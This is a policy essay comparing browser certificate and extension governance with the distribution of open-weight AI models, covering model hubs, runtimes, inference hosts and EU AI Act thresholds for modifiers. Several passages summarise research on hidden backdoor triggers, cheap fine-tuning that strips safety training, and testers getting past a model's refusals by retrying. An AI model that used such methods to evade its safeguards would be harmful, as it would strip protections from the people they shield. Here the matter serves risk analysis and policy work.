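# Lessons from browser security governance for open-weight AI models

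## Browsers, open-weight models and the problem they share

A web browser is a program that fetches pages from computers its user does not control and runs the code they contain. An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. In both cases, people use something a stranger made and have little means of inspecting it. Browser makers, chiefly Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, have had this problem since the 1990s and have built procedures for deciding which strangers to trust, which add-on programs to distribute and when to retire a dangerous feature. The sites and programs that distribute open-weight models have much less experience with the similar decisions they now face.

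Published work seldom compares browsers with open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) draws a parallel with the browser wars, when one company "tried to own the front door to the web", but the parallel concerns ownership more than security. Zeltser, in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, argues that the methods that keep web certificates trustworthy would strengthen any system of delegated trust. The candidates he names include software package repositories but not AI models. Whether AI models belong among them depends on how each technology works.

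### What a browser does on its user's behalf

When someone types in a bank's address, the browser looks up the bank's server, connects to it and receives a certificate, a small signed file that ties the bank's domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that vouches for such ties, signs the certificate. This is usually an intermediate CA, whose own certificate is signed by a root CA. The browser or operating system ships with a list of the roots it accepts, and the browser follows the signatures up to a root on that list and checks the name and the expiry date. Chrome and Safari also require proof that the certificate appears in a transparency log, a public record that can be added to but not secretly altered. The server then proves that it holds the matching key, and an encrypted session begins. If any check fails, the browser shows the user a full-page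 warning.

The certificate only establishes a site's identity. A fraudster who registers a misspelt version of the bank's name can get a valid certificate for it, and browsers handle that kind of fraud separately, using lists of known bad sites.

An extension is a small third-party program that runs inside the browser, such as an ad blocker or a password manager. Many extensions can read and change every page the user opens, so installing one gives a stranger a good deal of power. The user normally finds it in the browser maker's store. The browser downloads the package, checks its signature, displays the permissions it requires and installs it once the user agrees. The browser then updates the extension automatically, and the browser maker can disable it remotely if it turns out to be malicious.

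Browser makers have this power because few people change default settings and browsers update themselves. When a maker decides that its browser should refuse a certain kind of certificate, the new code reaches most users within weeks, and any website that depends on such certificates stops working for them. The loss of visitors is enough to make the website or its CA comply, without any law. Zeltser gives the chronology. Google proposed public logging of certificates in 2012, and Chrome was enforcing it by 2018. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, cut the maximum life of a certificate in steps from 60 months in 2012 to 200 days in 2026. Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, sold its certificate business after Google and Mozilla announced that they would phase out trust in it. An expert who dislikes a rule can often click past the warning or build a different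 browser from public source code, but hardly anyone does.

Four procedures have grown up around this power, and the comparison with AI models draws on each of them:

- A root program is a browser or operating-system maker's process for choosing which CAs its software trusts. It includes distrust, the decision to stop accepting a CA's certificates.
- Extension vetting covers the checks that a store makes before and after it publishes an extension.
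- Under coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and publishes after an agreed time.
- Deprecation is the announced, staged removal of a feature still in use. Browser makers gave websites more than three years' notice before they removed Flash, the plug-in that once played much of the web's video.

### One model's route to a laptop

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a developer who publishes the weights may withhold the training data and code, so the term "open-weight" implies less openness than "open source". Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases, and none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Someone who downloads such a model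 can inspect all its weights without being able to tell what data it was trained on.

One example is Qwen3.8-27B, a model with about 27 billion parameters that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. Developers of such models first train a base model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, then train it further to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse some requests. This later training can matter a great deal. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to the later training.

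Alibaba then uploads the weights to a model hub, a site that hosts and distributes other people's models. Hugging Face runs the largest. Each model there is stored in a repository, a folder with a history of its changes, alongside a model card that describes the model's uses and limitations.

Suppose a small legal-software firm wants the model to draft contracts in Portuguese. It downloads the weights and fine-tunes them, which means training them further on a few thousand contracts. To save money, it might instead train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that a user loads on top of the unchanged original. A hobbyist could then merge the firm's version with someone else's without any training, for instance by averaging the two sets of weights. Each result is a derivative that its maker can upload to the hub under a new name.

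The remaining obstacle is size. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes, more than the memory of most laptops. Quantisation stores the parameters at lower precision. At 4 bits each, the file shrinks to about 13.5 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. A different party often does this work. According to a summer 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, the hub's third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-tune builds. Finally, the user opens the file in a runtime, such as the popular Ollama or llama.cpp, which loads the model and runs it on the laptop. From then on, the laptop needs no internet connection.

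By this point several parties have handled the model, and the user may have heard only of Alibaba. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such long supply chains, often spread over several jurisdictions, make it easier for a single actor to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to establish who is accountable for it. A bank's website certificate also depends on a chain, but each issuer in that chain has signed the next certificate. On a model hub, the uploader generally just types into the model card which model theirs derives from.

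A second difference is that an extension stays connected to its store after installation, whereas a model file on a laptop stays unchanged until its owner replaces it.

### Harm to the downloader and harm by the downloader

The Portuguese contract model could contain malware that steals passwords when the runtime opens the file, or a backdoor (a behaviour that stays inactive until a particular phrase appears in a prompt). Either would harm the person who downloaded the model, who would be grateful to anyone who prevented it.

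When the downloader causes the harm, the model does what its user wants and the damage falls on other people. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They also report that modified image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Hacking is a newer worry. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research institute's findings, includes an October 2026 report on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Criminals can download the same model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its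 controls.

Controls inside an open-weight model are weak against a determined owner. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed the options in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Anyone can switch off a content filter that ships alongside the weights. A few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to undo fine-tuning methods meant to make a model resist tampering. Removing dangerous material from the training data was over ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. Even so, Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make doing so laborious.

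Browser security deals almost entirely with harm to the downloader. Default settings are effective there because the user and the browser maker are on the same side against a third party, so the user has no motive to defeat them. A user who clicks past a warning anyway mostly bears the consequences alone. The same defaults are close to useless against a person who wants what they block, because that person will find another runtime or hub, or get the file from a friend. A rough test for any proposed rule on models, inferred here from the browser record, is whether the user would turn it off if they could.

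Browsers do sometimes restrict their own users. To play films from streaming services, most browsers include a closed module that decrypts the video and hinders copying. This works fairly well because the streaming service keeps the decryption keys and will not send them to a browser that lacks the module. The developer of an open-weight model has nothing left to withhold, because everything of value is already on the user's disk.

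Some cases fall in between. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, seemingly harmless fine-tuning, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change. If the legal firm sells such a model on, its customers may suffer more than it does. But the firm would have welcomed a warning, and that matters more than who is harmed when choosing a procedure. A hub can therefore treat this case much as it treats malware.

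### How many models, and how capable

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists over 3 million models on the site. The company's autumn report gives the same figure, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary. The report adds that users created about 2 million new repositories for models, datasets and demonstration apps in the first ten months of 2026, or more than 6,500 a day. Alibaba's Qwen family has over 170,000 derivatives, up from 151,448 in the summer report.

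No team of reviewers could examine all of this by hand, but downloads are extremely concentrated. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on the summer report, 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. The hub held 2.96 million models at that time, so the 1.5% comes to roughly 44,000. Reviewing those closely would cover nearly every download, which would help against malware. It would help much less against harm by downloaders, since a single copy may be enough. Most downloads are also of small, less powerful models. Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion for just 1%.

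The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a composite index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, the lag was 177 days. Other measures of general ability give similar results. Hugging Face's autumn report, as relayed by 凤凰网, put the lag at two to five months, and Epoch AI's analysis of releases from January to May 2026 found an average of four months.

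The lag looks somewhat longer on hacking. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Earlier that year, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two studies used different tests on different models, so the higher October estimate is poor evidence that the gap has widened again. Safeguards barely slowed AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

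All these figures count from the day a closed model became public. Raschka notes that developers may have had equally strong models in private before then, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best existing models than the figures suggest. The public date is still the useful one for defenders. AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, when people with access to the strongest closed systems can find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities circulate without the same safeguards. That time is short by the standards of browser governance, where Google took about six years to go from proposing certificate logs to enforcing them in Chrome. The figures above suggest that a capability that first appears in a closed model can be on a hub within two to seven months.

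## Who is able to enforce a rule on open-weight models

A browser maker can enforce a rule because nearly everything its users do on the web passes through its program. No company has that much control over the use of open-weight models. The developer, the hub, the maker of the runtime, the firm that rents out computing power and the employer who owns the laptop each have some control, and legislators can put pressure on some of them.

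Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* divides these parties into four groups: model providers, who train and release models; model adapters, who fine-tune them; hosting services; and application developers, who build products. The paper came out of a workshop that the non-profit held with the code-hosting company GitHub in April 2024. It uses the example of sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. A provider can screen the training data, an adapter can add a filter, a hosting service can act against models tailored to produce such images, and an application developer can build in detection and a way to report abuse. Runtimes are not a separate group, although they are the closest equivalent to a browser.

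*Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), by the founder of the widely used website-building software Drupal, argues from a similar map that developers should answer for testing and release, distributors for provenance and file integrity, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. This is a sensible way to assign blame after harm, but to prevent harm, a party must also be able to refuse users something they cannot easily get elsewhere.

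### Developers and hubs

A developer has more control over a model than anyone else until release, and almost none afterwards. Before release, it knows the training data and test results, and it can decline to publish the model or publish it in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that after release, developers can no longer monitor use, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. It identifies distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy models as the main remaining points of control. Z.ai, a developer with an interest in finding that responsibility lies with others, co-wrote the framework, but the Partnership on AI agrees that developers lose control after release.

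The developer still has the licence, which can forbid harmful uses. As the Partnership on AI notes, usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence. Doing so takes money and an identifiable defendant. Derivatives uploaded to hubs also do not reliably keep the original model's restrictions, according to research cited by Tse and colleagues.

A hub stores every uploaded file on its own servers, along with the uploader's account and the download count. It can reject a file, hide it from search, require a login or delete it. Its reach is wide. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language model adoption, calls Hugging Face the primary destination for these models, and a small share of the site's models draws nearly all its downloads. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because one download may serve a whole company or nobody. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025)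 warns that few sources measure how much people use open models and that few of those are reliable, and it treats filtered download counts as the best substitute.

Hugging Face often lacks basic information about the models it hosts. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) collected records for all 3,030,698 public models on the site and found a model card for only 66.4% of them. The study counted any card that existed, so some may be nearly empty. *The ATOM Report* had to rely on uploaders to name the parent model when it traced derivatives, and an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the parent out.

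Anyone who knows what they want can easily bypass a model hub. The Partnership on AI observes that enforcement depends on user logins, so it works better on uploaders than on downloaders. A banned uploader can open another account, move to another hub or share the file directly.

Deletion still has some effect on ordinary users. Tse and colleagues distinguish these users, who run what they find, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. An ordinary user does not need to know how to strip a model's safeguards if a professional team has already published a copy without them. If a hub deletes that copy, the user has to do some of the work, and many will not.

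### Runtimes, hosts and employers

A runtime opens the model file, so it could first check the file's signature or compare the file with a list of known bad ones. It also handles every prompt and reply. In practice, usually only the user controls it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that runtimes such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run quantised models on consumer hardware, away from the monitoring that a cloud service allows.

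A user who dislikes a runtime's check can switch it off, install another runtime or, where the source code is public, remove the check and rebuild the program. Browser users can do the same, but websites are built and tested for the main browsers, so someone who leaves them finds that pages break. A model file in a common format works about equally well in several runtimes, so a runtime with an annoying check would lose users much faster than Chrome would.

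An inference host runs the model on its own machines and sells the output. It can see each request, reply and paying account and refuse any of them, so it can enforce a rule far more effectively than a site that only offers files. Users can avoid the host by downloading the weights and running the model themselves, but few people have the hardware to do this with the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, and for that reason Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Hosts could therefore do a good deal about the newest hacking capabilities, but very little about the modified image models that people use to make child abuse material, because those run on a home graphics card.

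A cloud company that rents out bare processors may know only who is paying and how heavily the machines are being used. The supply of such processors is concentrated. Gomes cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions and 30 of those offered graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that large models run on. The United States and China together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. If only one government imposed a rule, a determined customer could still rent in plenty of other places. Gomes would build checks into the chips themselves, so that a processor could prove what it was running. Chips already in use lack such checks, and replacing them would take years.

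An employer can see what staff install on company machines and what its suppliers deliver. It can refuse a model at purchase, block a model hub on its network or permit only files from an approved list. Unlike a hobbyist, it has legal risks and customers to consider, so it usually wants the protection these rules give, though its staff may not. According to Gomes, a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner found that 69% of their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Most of those tools were not open-weight models, but a model file that runs offline would be harder to notice. An employer's rule also protects only the employer and its customers.

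### Four questions to ask of a borrowed mechanism

Each of these parties can enforce some rules and not others. Four questions, inferred here from the browser record, help to tell which:

1. Does someone stand between the model and the user by default? A browser checks certificates without its user arranging anything. A hub has that position at the first download and a runtime each time the file opens, but the user picks both.
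2. Can anyone check the property on the file? A browser verifies a signature in a fraction of a second. A hub can check a model's file format or its publisher's signature almost as quickly. To learn whether the model will help to write ransomware, someone has to run it on many prompts, and a hidden trigger phrase may never come up.
3. Does the user want the rule enforced?
4. Can anyone reach copies already downloaded? Browser makers can do this with extensions, but a model file contacts nobody. A runtime could consult a list of withdrawn files before loading one, provided the laptop is online and the owner leaves the check on.

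The table applies them to one browser rule and four possible rules for models.

| Rule | Someone in between by default? | Checkable on the file? | Wanted by the user? | Old copies within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A browser refuses certificates from a distrusted CA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the next visit |
| A hub blocks model files that contain malware | Yes, for most downloads | Largely | Yes | Only if runtimes check a list |
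| A hub removes models with a hidden backdoor | Yes, for most downloads | Rarely | Yes | Only if runtimes check a list |
| A hub removes models stripped of their refusals | Yes, until the user goes elsewhere | Only by running the model | Not by those seeking one | No |
| An inference host refuses hacking requests to a very large model | Yes, for users without the hardware | No, but the host can read the requests | Not by the attacker | Only those on the host's machines |

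The third question, whether the user is willing to comply, matters most because its answer changes how much the others matter. A willing user will delete a backdoored model even if the warning comes late, so an imperfect list still helps somewhat. If the user is unwilling, enforcement depends entirely on the first question, and the intermediary must control something the user cannot get elsewhere. That can be hardware for the largest models, but nobody controls anything similar for a model that fits on a laptop.

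### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

Legislators are the remaining candidate, and they act indirectly. A regulator relies on what companies report and what outsiders uncover, and it changes behaviour mainly through fines. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly one that can do many different kinds of task. The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is the provider, so Hugging Face does not become the provider of models that others upload to it.

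It is less clear whether someone who fine-tunes another developer's model becomes a provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds a legal basis for this in two parts of the Act. Under Recital 97, fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a new model, and under Article 3(3), whoever develops a model and places it on the market is its provider. (Article 25 separately makes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system the provider of that system.) The Act does not specify how large a change to a model must be to make it a new one.

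The European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the large-scale danger that the most capable models may pose to the public. Its indicator of such a change is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

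Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* records that an earlier draft had a single cut-off of around 3 × 10²¹ operations. The Commission says it chose a relative threshold instead because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model. A relative threshold treats people who modify large models the same as people who modify small ones.

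The one-third figure still appears in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which adds that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Before then, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, its AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and planned to intensify those discussions afterwards.

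An example shows how high the threshold is. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Two of the six go into computing the model's output and four into working out how to correct it. The guidelines express this as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

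| Training | Tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3 times |
| EU threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Fine-tune on a few thousand contracts | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 2 millionths |
| Fine-tune on ten harmful examples | 50,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1 hundred-millionth |

The last row assumes examples of 500 tokens each and ten passes through them. The number of parameters is the same before and after, so it cancels out and the comparison depends on the amount of text. The legal firm with its Portuguese contracts would need 5 trillion tokens to become a provider, half a million times what it has. Even the draft's much lower cut-off was more than 6,000 times too high to cover the firm. The European Commission accepted that few modifications would meet the criterion at first, and described it as preparation for a time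 when modifiers use more compute.

A modifier who crossed the threshold would have duties covering only the modification, such as the new training data. These duties become heavy only if the original model counts as one with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations. The modifier must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the new version.

### Removing safeguards, and the case for sparing small modifiers

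Gomes argues that this leaves a "regulatory blind spot", because the most dangerous modifications need hardly any compute. The evidence Gomes cites is strong. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, ten hostile examples were enough to compromise a model's safety training, for under $0.20 through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. The table's ten-example row is modelled on that attack.

Compute is also a poor guide to new capabilities. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a study by Davidson and colleagues of cheap ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or teaching it to use a web browser. Most of these improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

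The Commission's one-third figure is only an indicator; the test is whether the change is significant. Officials could decide that someone who removes the refusals from a very capable model has changed its systemic risk, however little compute that took. But the FAQ ties the exceptional circumstances specifically to the one-third figure, so nobody can count on them doing so.

A lower threshold would not help much either, because the duties it would trigger do not require any change to the model. The 8-billion-parameter model falls well short of the systemic-risk line. If its modifier became a provider and released the result under an open-source licence, the Act's exemptions would leave only the duties to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training content. Someone who had removed every safeguard by training on ten examples would have to summarise those examples but would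 not have to restore the safeguards.

There are good reasons not to regulate small modifiers. Williams and colleagues point out that these modifiers are numerous and varied, that they often know too little about the underlying model to judge what they have changed, and that regulation tends to burden small organisations most. Some modifiers also make models safer, and no regulator could read all the paperwork if every modifier submitted it.

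Few uploaders seem to consider the Act. Of more than 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and demonstration apps on Hugging Face, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 1,394 that referred to it in a relevant way, about 0.03%. They searched in September 2026, when the Commission could already impose fines. Most of the references were short statements that the uploader complied or that users were responsible. One uploader denied that the Act covered their model, citing a compute threshold that appears only in the Commission's guidelines. The low count suggests that most uploaders would not notice a new duty imposed on all of them, though it does not prove that any are in breach, since the Act may require little or nothing for many of these models.

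Exempting modifiers leaves open who is responsible for the change. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, takes the guidelines to imply that the original provider stays responsible for modifications below the threshold, although it had no part in them. Orrick sees an exception where the modifier markets the model under its own name. People who upload models to a hub do something close to this every day, so a broad reading of the exception would turn many people whom the Commission says it wants to spare into providers.

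Williams and colleagues write that policymakers could regulate modifiers directly, require the original developers to limit what modifiers can do, or rely on guidance and existing liability law. They recommend guidance now, some duties on original developers, and targeted duties on modifiers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Requiring developers to limit modifiers is the weakest option for open weights, because developers can't restrict what people do to the weights after publishing them.

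A law can also target a model's purpose, regardless of how much compute went into it. Williams and colleagues mention that in 2025 the British government proposed an offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. The offence could cover a fine-tune on ten examples as easily as a large one. Such a law can also apply to a copy already on someone's disk, though the police would first need a reason to search the disk.

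## How browsers admit, watch and remove certificate authorities

A browser maker's root program supervises certificate authorities that the browser maker does not own, many of them abroad. It cannot fine them and can only decide whether its software accepts their certificates. Over the past fifteen years, browser makers have built an elaborate procedure around that power, with entry requirements, public investigations and penalties of varying severity. Anyone who proposes to vouch for the publishers of AI models can learn from how this procedure has worked.

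### Why one bad authority endangers every site

A CA signs certificates with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so a CA's private keys are its most valuable assets. According to Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*, a CA keeps its root key offline in a physically secure place. It uses that key for little besides signing the intermediates' certificates. If there is a problem with an intermediate, a browser can block it without blocking the root.

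This arrangement limits the damage within one CA, but a browser accepts a certificate for any website from any CA on its list. Even if a bank chooses a careful CA, a careless one can still sign a certificate in the bank's name, and the browser will accept it. Domain owners can publish a record of the CAs they have authorised, and according to *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, CAs have had to check these records since 2017. This check prevents honest mistakes, but someone who steals a CA's private key can sign certificates without checking the record.

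Users can't easily protect themselves either. CAs often sign one another's intermediates (cross-signing), so a user who deletes one root may still trust the same intermediate through another. Grindal and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that even a knowledgeable user cannot in practice distrust a particular CA. *From Chains to Trees*, an essay on the web's certificate system, attributes nearly every interesting failure to the mismatch between the network of signatures and the hierarchy of accountability behind it.

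Rival browser makers cooperate in overseeing certificate authorities because a bad one threatens all their users at once. They publish their lists of trusted roots, although they could keep them private. Grindal and colleagues attribute this to self-interest, since every browser maker gains when people feel safe enough to shop and bank online.

### Getting onto the list and staying there

A certificate authority (CA) applies to each root program separately. It submits a written account of its practices and an outside auditor's report, and Mozilla also opens the application to public discussion. Chrome requires a CA's value to users to exceed the risk of including it, so even a CA with a long history has to keep justifying its place.

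The checks can be very detailed. In November 2025, while evaluating an application from the Indian CA eMudhra, Chrome's staff compared dates in a database that the browser makers share. According to an incident report on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, they found that eMudhra had created two intermediate certificates and their cross-signed copies on 11 July 2024 but had not registered them until 23 September, although Chrome's policy required registration within seven days.

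Once admitted, a CA must follow the Baseline Requirements, the common rules of the CA/Browser Forum. These require it, for example, to give a preliminary answer to a reported problem within 24 hours and to revoke a wrongly issued certificate within five days. The Forum cannot punish anyone, but CAs obey its rules because the root programs require them to.

A CA that breaks a rule has to explain the breach on Bugzilla, Mozilla's tracker, where anyone can read the report and ask questions. The reports follow a fixed format that covers when the breach began and ended, which rule the CA broke, who noticed and how many certificates were affected. In June 2025 the CA Sectigo emailed another CA, eMudhra, about invalid signatures on eMudhra's lists of withdrawn certificates. eMudhra's filters quarantined the message, and the company acted only after a second one arrived three days later. Bugzilla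 has a report on the signatures, which affected six intermediates, and Mozilla opened a separate case for the missed 24-hour deadline.

Root programs also use these reports to judge how a CA is run. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, a practitioner's commentary, explains that they want a CA to find the real cause, learn from earlier incidents and do what it promised. They give little credit for arguing that the rule should change or that the violation had nothing to do with security.

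Browsers sometimes remove a root even though the CA has done nothing wrong. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* sets a schedule for ending trust in a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old. From September 2027, according to DigiCert, a large CA, Chrome will allow each CA only two active roots for websites. Chrome had already announced that it would retire three of DigiCert's roots on 1 July 2026. DigiCert told customers in *Google Chrome Root Removal* that certificates issued before that date would work until they expired. These routine removals give CAs and their customers regular practice at moving from one root to another.

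### Certificate Transparency

In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates. They used one that covered Google's subdomains to intercept Gmail traffic in Iran. Browsers removed DigiNotar's root entirely, the first time they had done this to a CA, but outsiders still had no list of what any CA had issued. In 2014 India's National Informatics Centre issued false certificates, and the country's supervisor of CAs investigated and reported that there were only four. Google's *Maintaining digital certificate security* (2014) cited the episode as further evidence that the web needed Certificate Transparency, the company's own system of public logs.

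The system works as follows:

1. Before it issues a certificate, the CA sends a near-final copy to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to add the entry, normally within a day.
3. The CA puts the SCTs into the finished certificate. A browser that enforces the system checks them and refuses a certificate that lacks them.

A log keeps its entries in a structure called a Merkle tree, which makes secret changes detectable. A hash function, H, turns data of any length into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data change at all. The log hashes every certificate, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains. For four certificates a, b, c and d, this top hash is

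H( H( H(a) ‖ H(b) ) ‖ H( H(c) ‖ H(d) ) )

where ‖ means placing two values end to end. To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies H(d) and the combined hash for a and b. Anyone can then recompute the top hash from c and compare it with the one the operator has signed. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a billion certificates needs only about 30. A similar proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's in the same order. If the operator altered an old entry, the new tree would no longer fit the top hash that other people had already saved.

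An SCT is only a promise to log a certificate. *From Chains to Trees* describes a planned replacement, Merkle Tree Certificates, that would make logging part of issuing a certificate. The CA would log each certificate in its own tree, and the certificate would carry proof that it was logged. Zeltser thinks broad browser support is unlikely before 2027.

Neither design lets a browser check whether a site's owner asked for the certificate, so someone has to read the logs to find unauthorised ones. Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a website lookup service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare's alerts missed them, and an outside researcher found them in September 2025. Microsoft trusted Fina, so users of its Edge browser and of other Windows programs were exposed in the meantime.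 Smaller organisations will probably miss unauthorised certificates too, since Cloudflare, with all its expertise, missed them for one of its best-known addresses.

### From Symantec to Entrust

Browser makers could cut off DigiNotar at once because it was small, but Symantec was too large for that. Over several years, Symantec had issued certificates improperly, including test certificates for domains it did not control. Google and Mozilla announced a plan in 2017 to phase out trust in its old infrastructure, and Chrome finished doing so in 2018. The case showed that browser makers could remove even a CA of that size if they gave websites time to move.

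The procedure had matured by 27 June 2024, when Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a public CA for over two decades. Google attributed the decision to six years of compliance failures and unmet promises (*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2024). Dickson (2024), in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, set out the case in more detail on a public mailing list, describing nine kinds of failure with 36 supporting references. Entrust had repeatedly broken the Baseline Requirements, in some cases wilfully, filed late and incomplete incident reports, failed to identify root causes, and often appeared to blame others.

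Entrust submitted two reports before Google decided. The first fell short of what Chrome and the wider community expected. Dickson considered the second "superficially improved" but found no convincing evidence of change, and thought its promises resembled earlier ones that Entrust had not kept. Google did not rule out Entrust's return if it carried out its latest plans.

Google chose a cutoff that did not affect existing certificates. Chrome would keep accepting an Entrust certificate if its earliest SCT was dated on or before 31 October 2024, and would show a full-page warning if the SCT was later. In September Google moved the cutoff to 11 November to coincide with the release of Chrome 131. The rule uses the log's timestamp because a CA writes the dates in its own certificates and could backdate them. WoSign, a Chinese CA that Mozilla and Apple distrusted in 2016, had backdated certificates.

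The rules at the time limited certificates to 398 days, so the last Entrust certificates that Chrome accepted would expire by mid-December 2025. A site owner could renew with Entrust just before the cutoff and gain about a year, though Google pointed out that this only delayed the move to another CA. Administrators could simulate the cutoff in Chrome before it took effect to see which of their sites would fail. A company that used Entrust certificates on its internal network could override the decision by installing the root on its own machines. The plan did not cover Chrome on iPhones, because Apple's policies prevent Google from using its own root list there.

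Entrust's chief executive replied within days in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024). Wilkinson wrote that the company had misinterpreted the Forum's requirements and that its attempts to fix the problem had caused further errors that were "non-security" in nature. Entrust had also given customers more than the five days allowed to replace faulty certificates. Wilkinson acknowledged that Entrust might have prevented some of these incidents if it had fully kept its earlier commitments. The company had since moved its compliance staff into a larger global team and created two boards to review changes.

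The two accounts differ more on how much the facts matter than on the facts themselves. Neither describes an attacker using an Entrust certificate, and a customer who had to find a new CA could reasonably have thought the penalty severe. But outsiders see very little of a CA's internal workings, so its handling of minor errors is some of the best evidence they have of how it would handle a stolen key. A CA that gives customers extra time after a formatting mistake may well do the same in an emergency. If that inference from the record is correct, Google was right to act before anyone was hurt.

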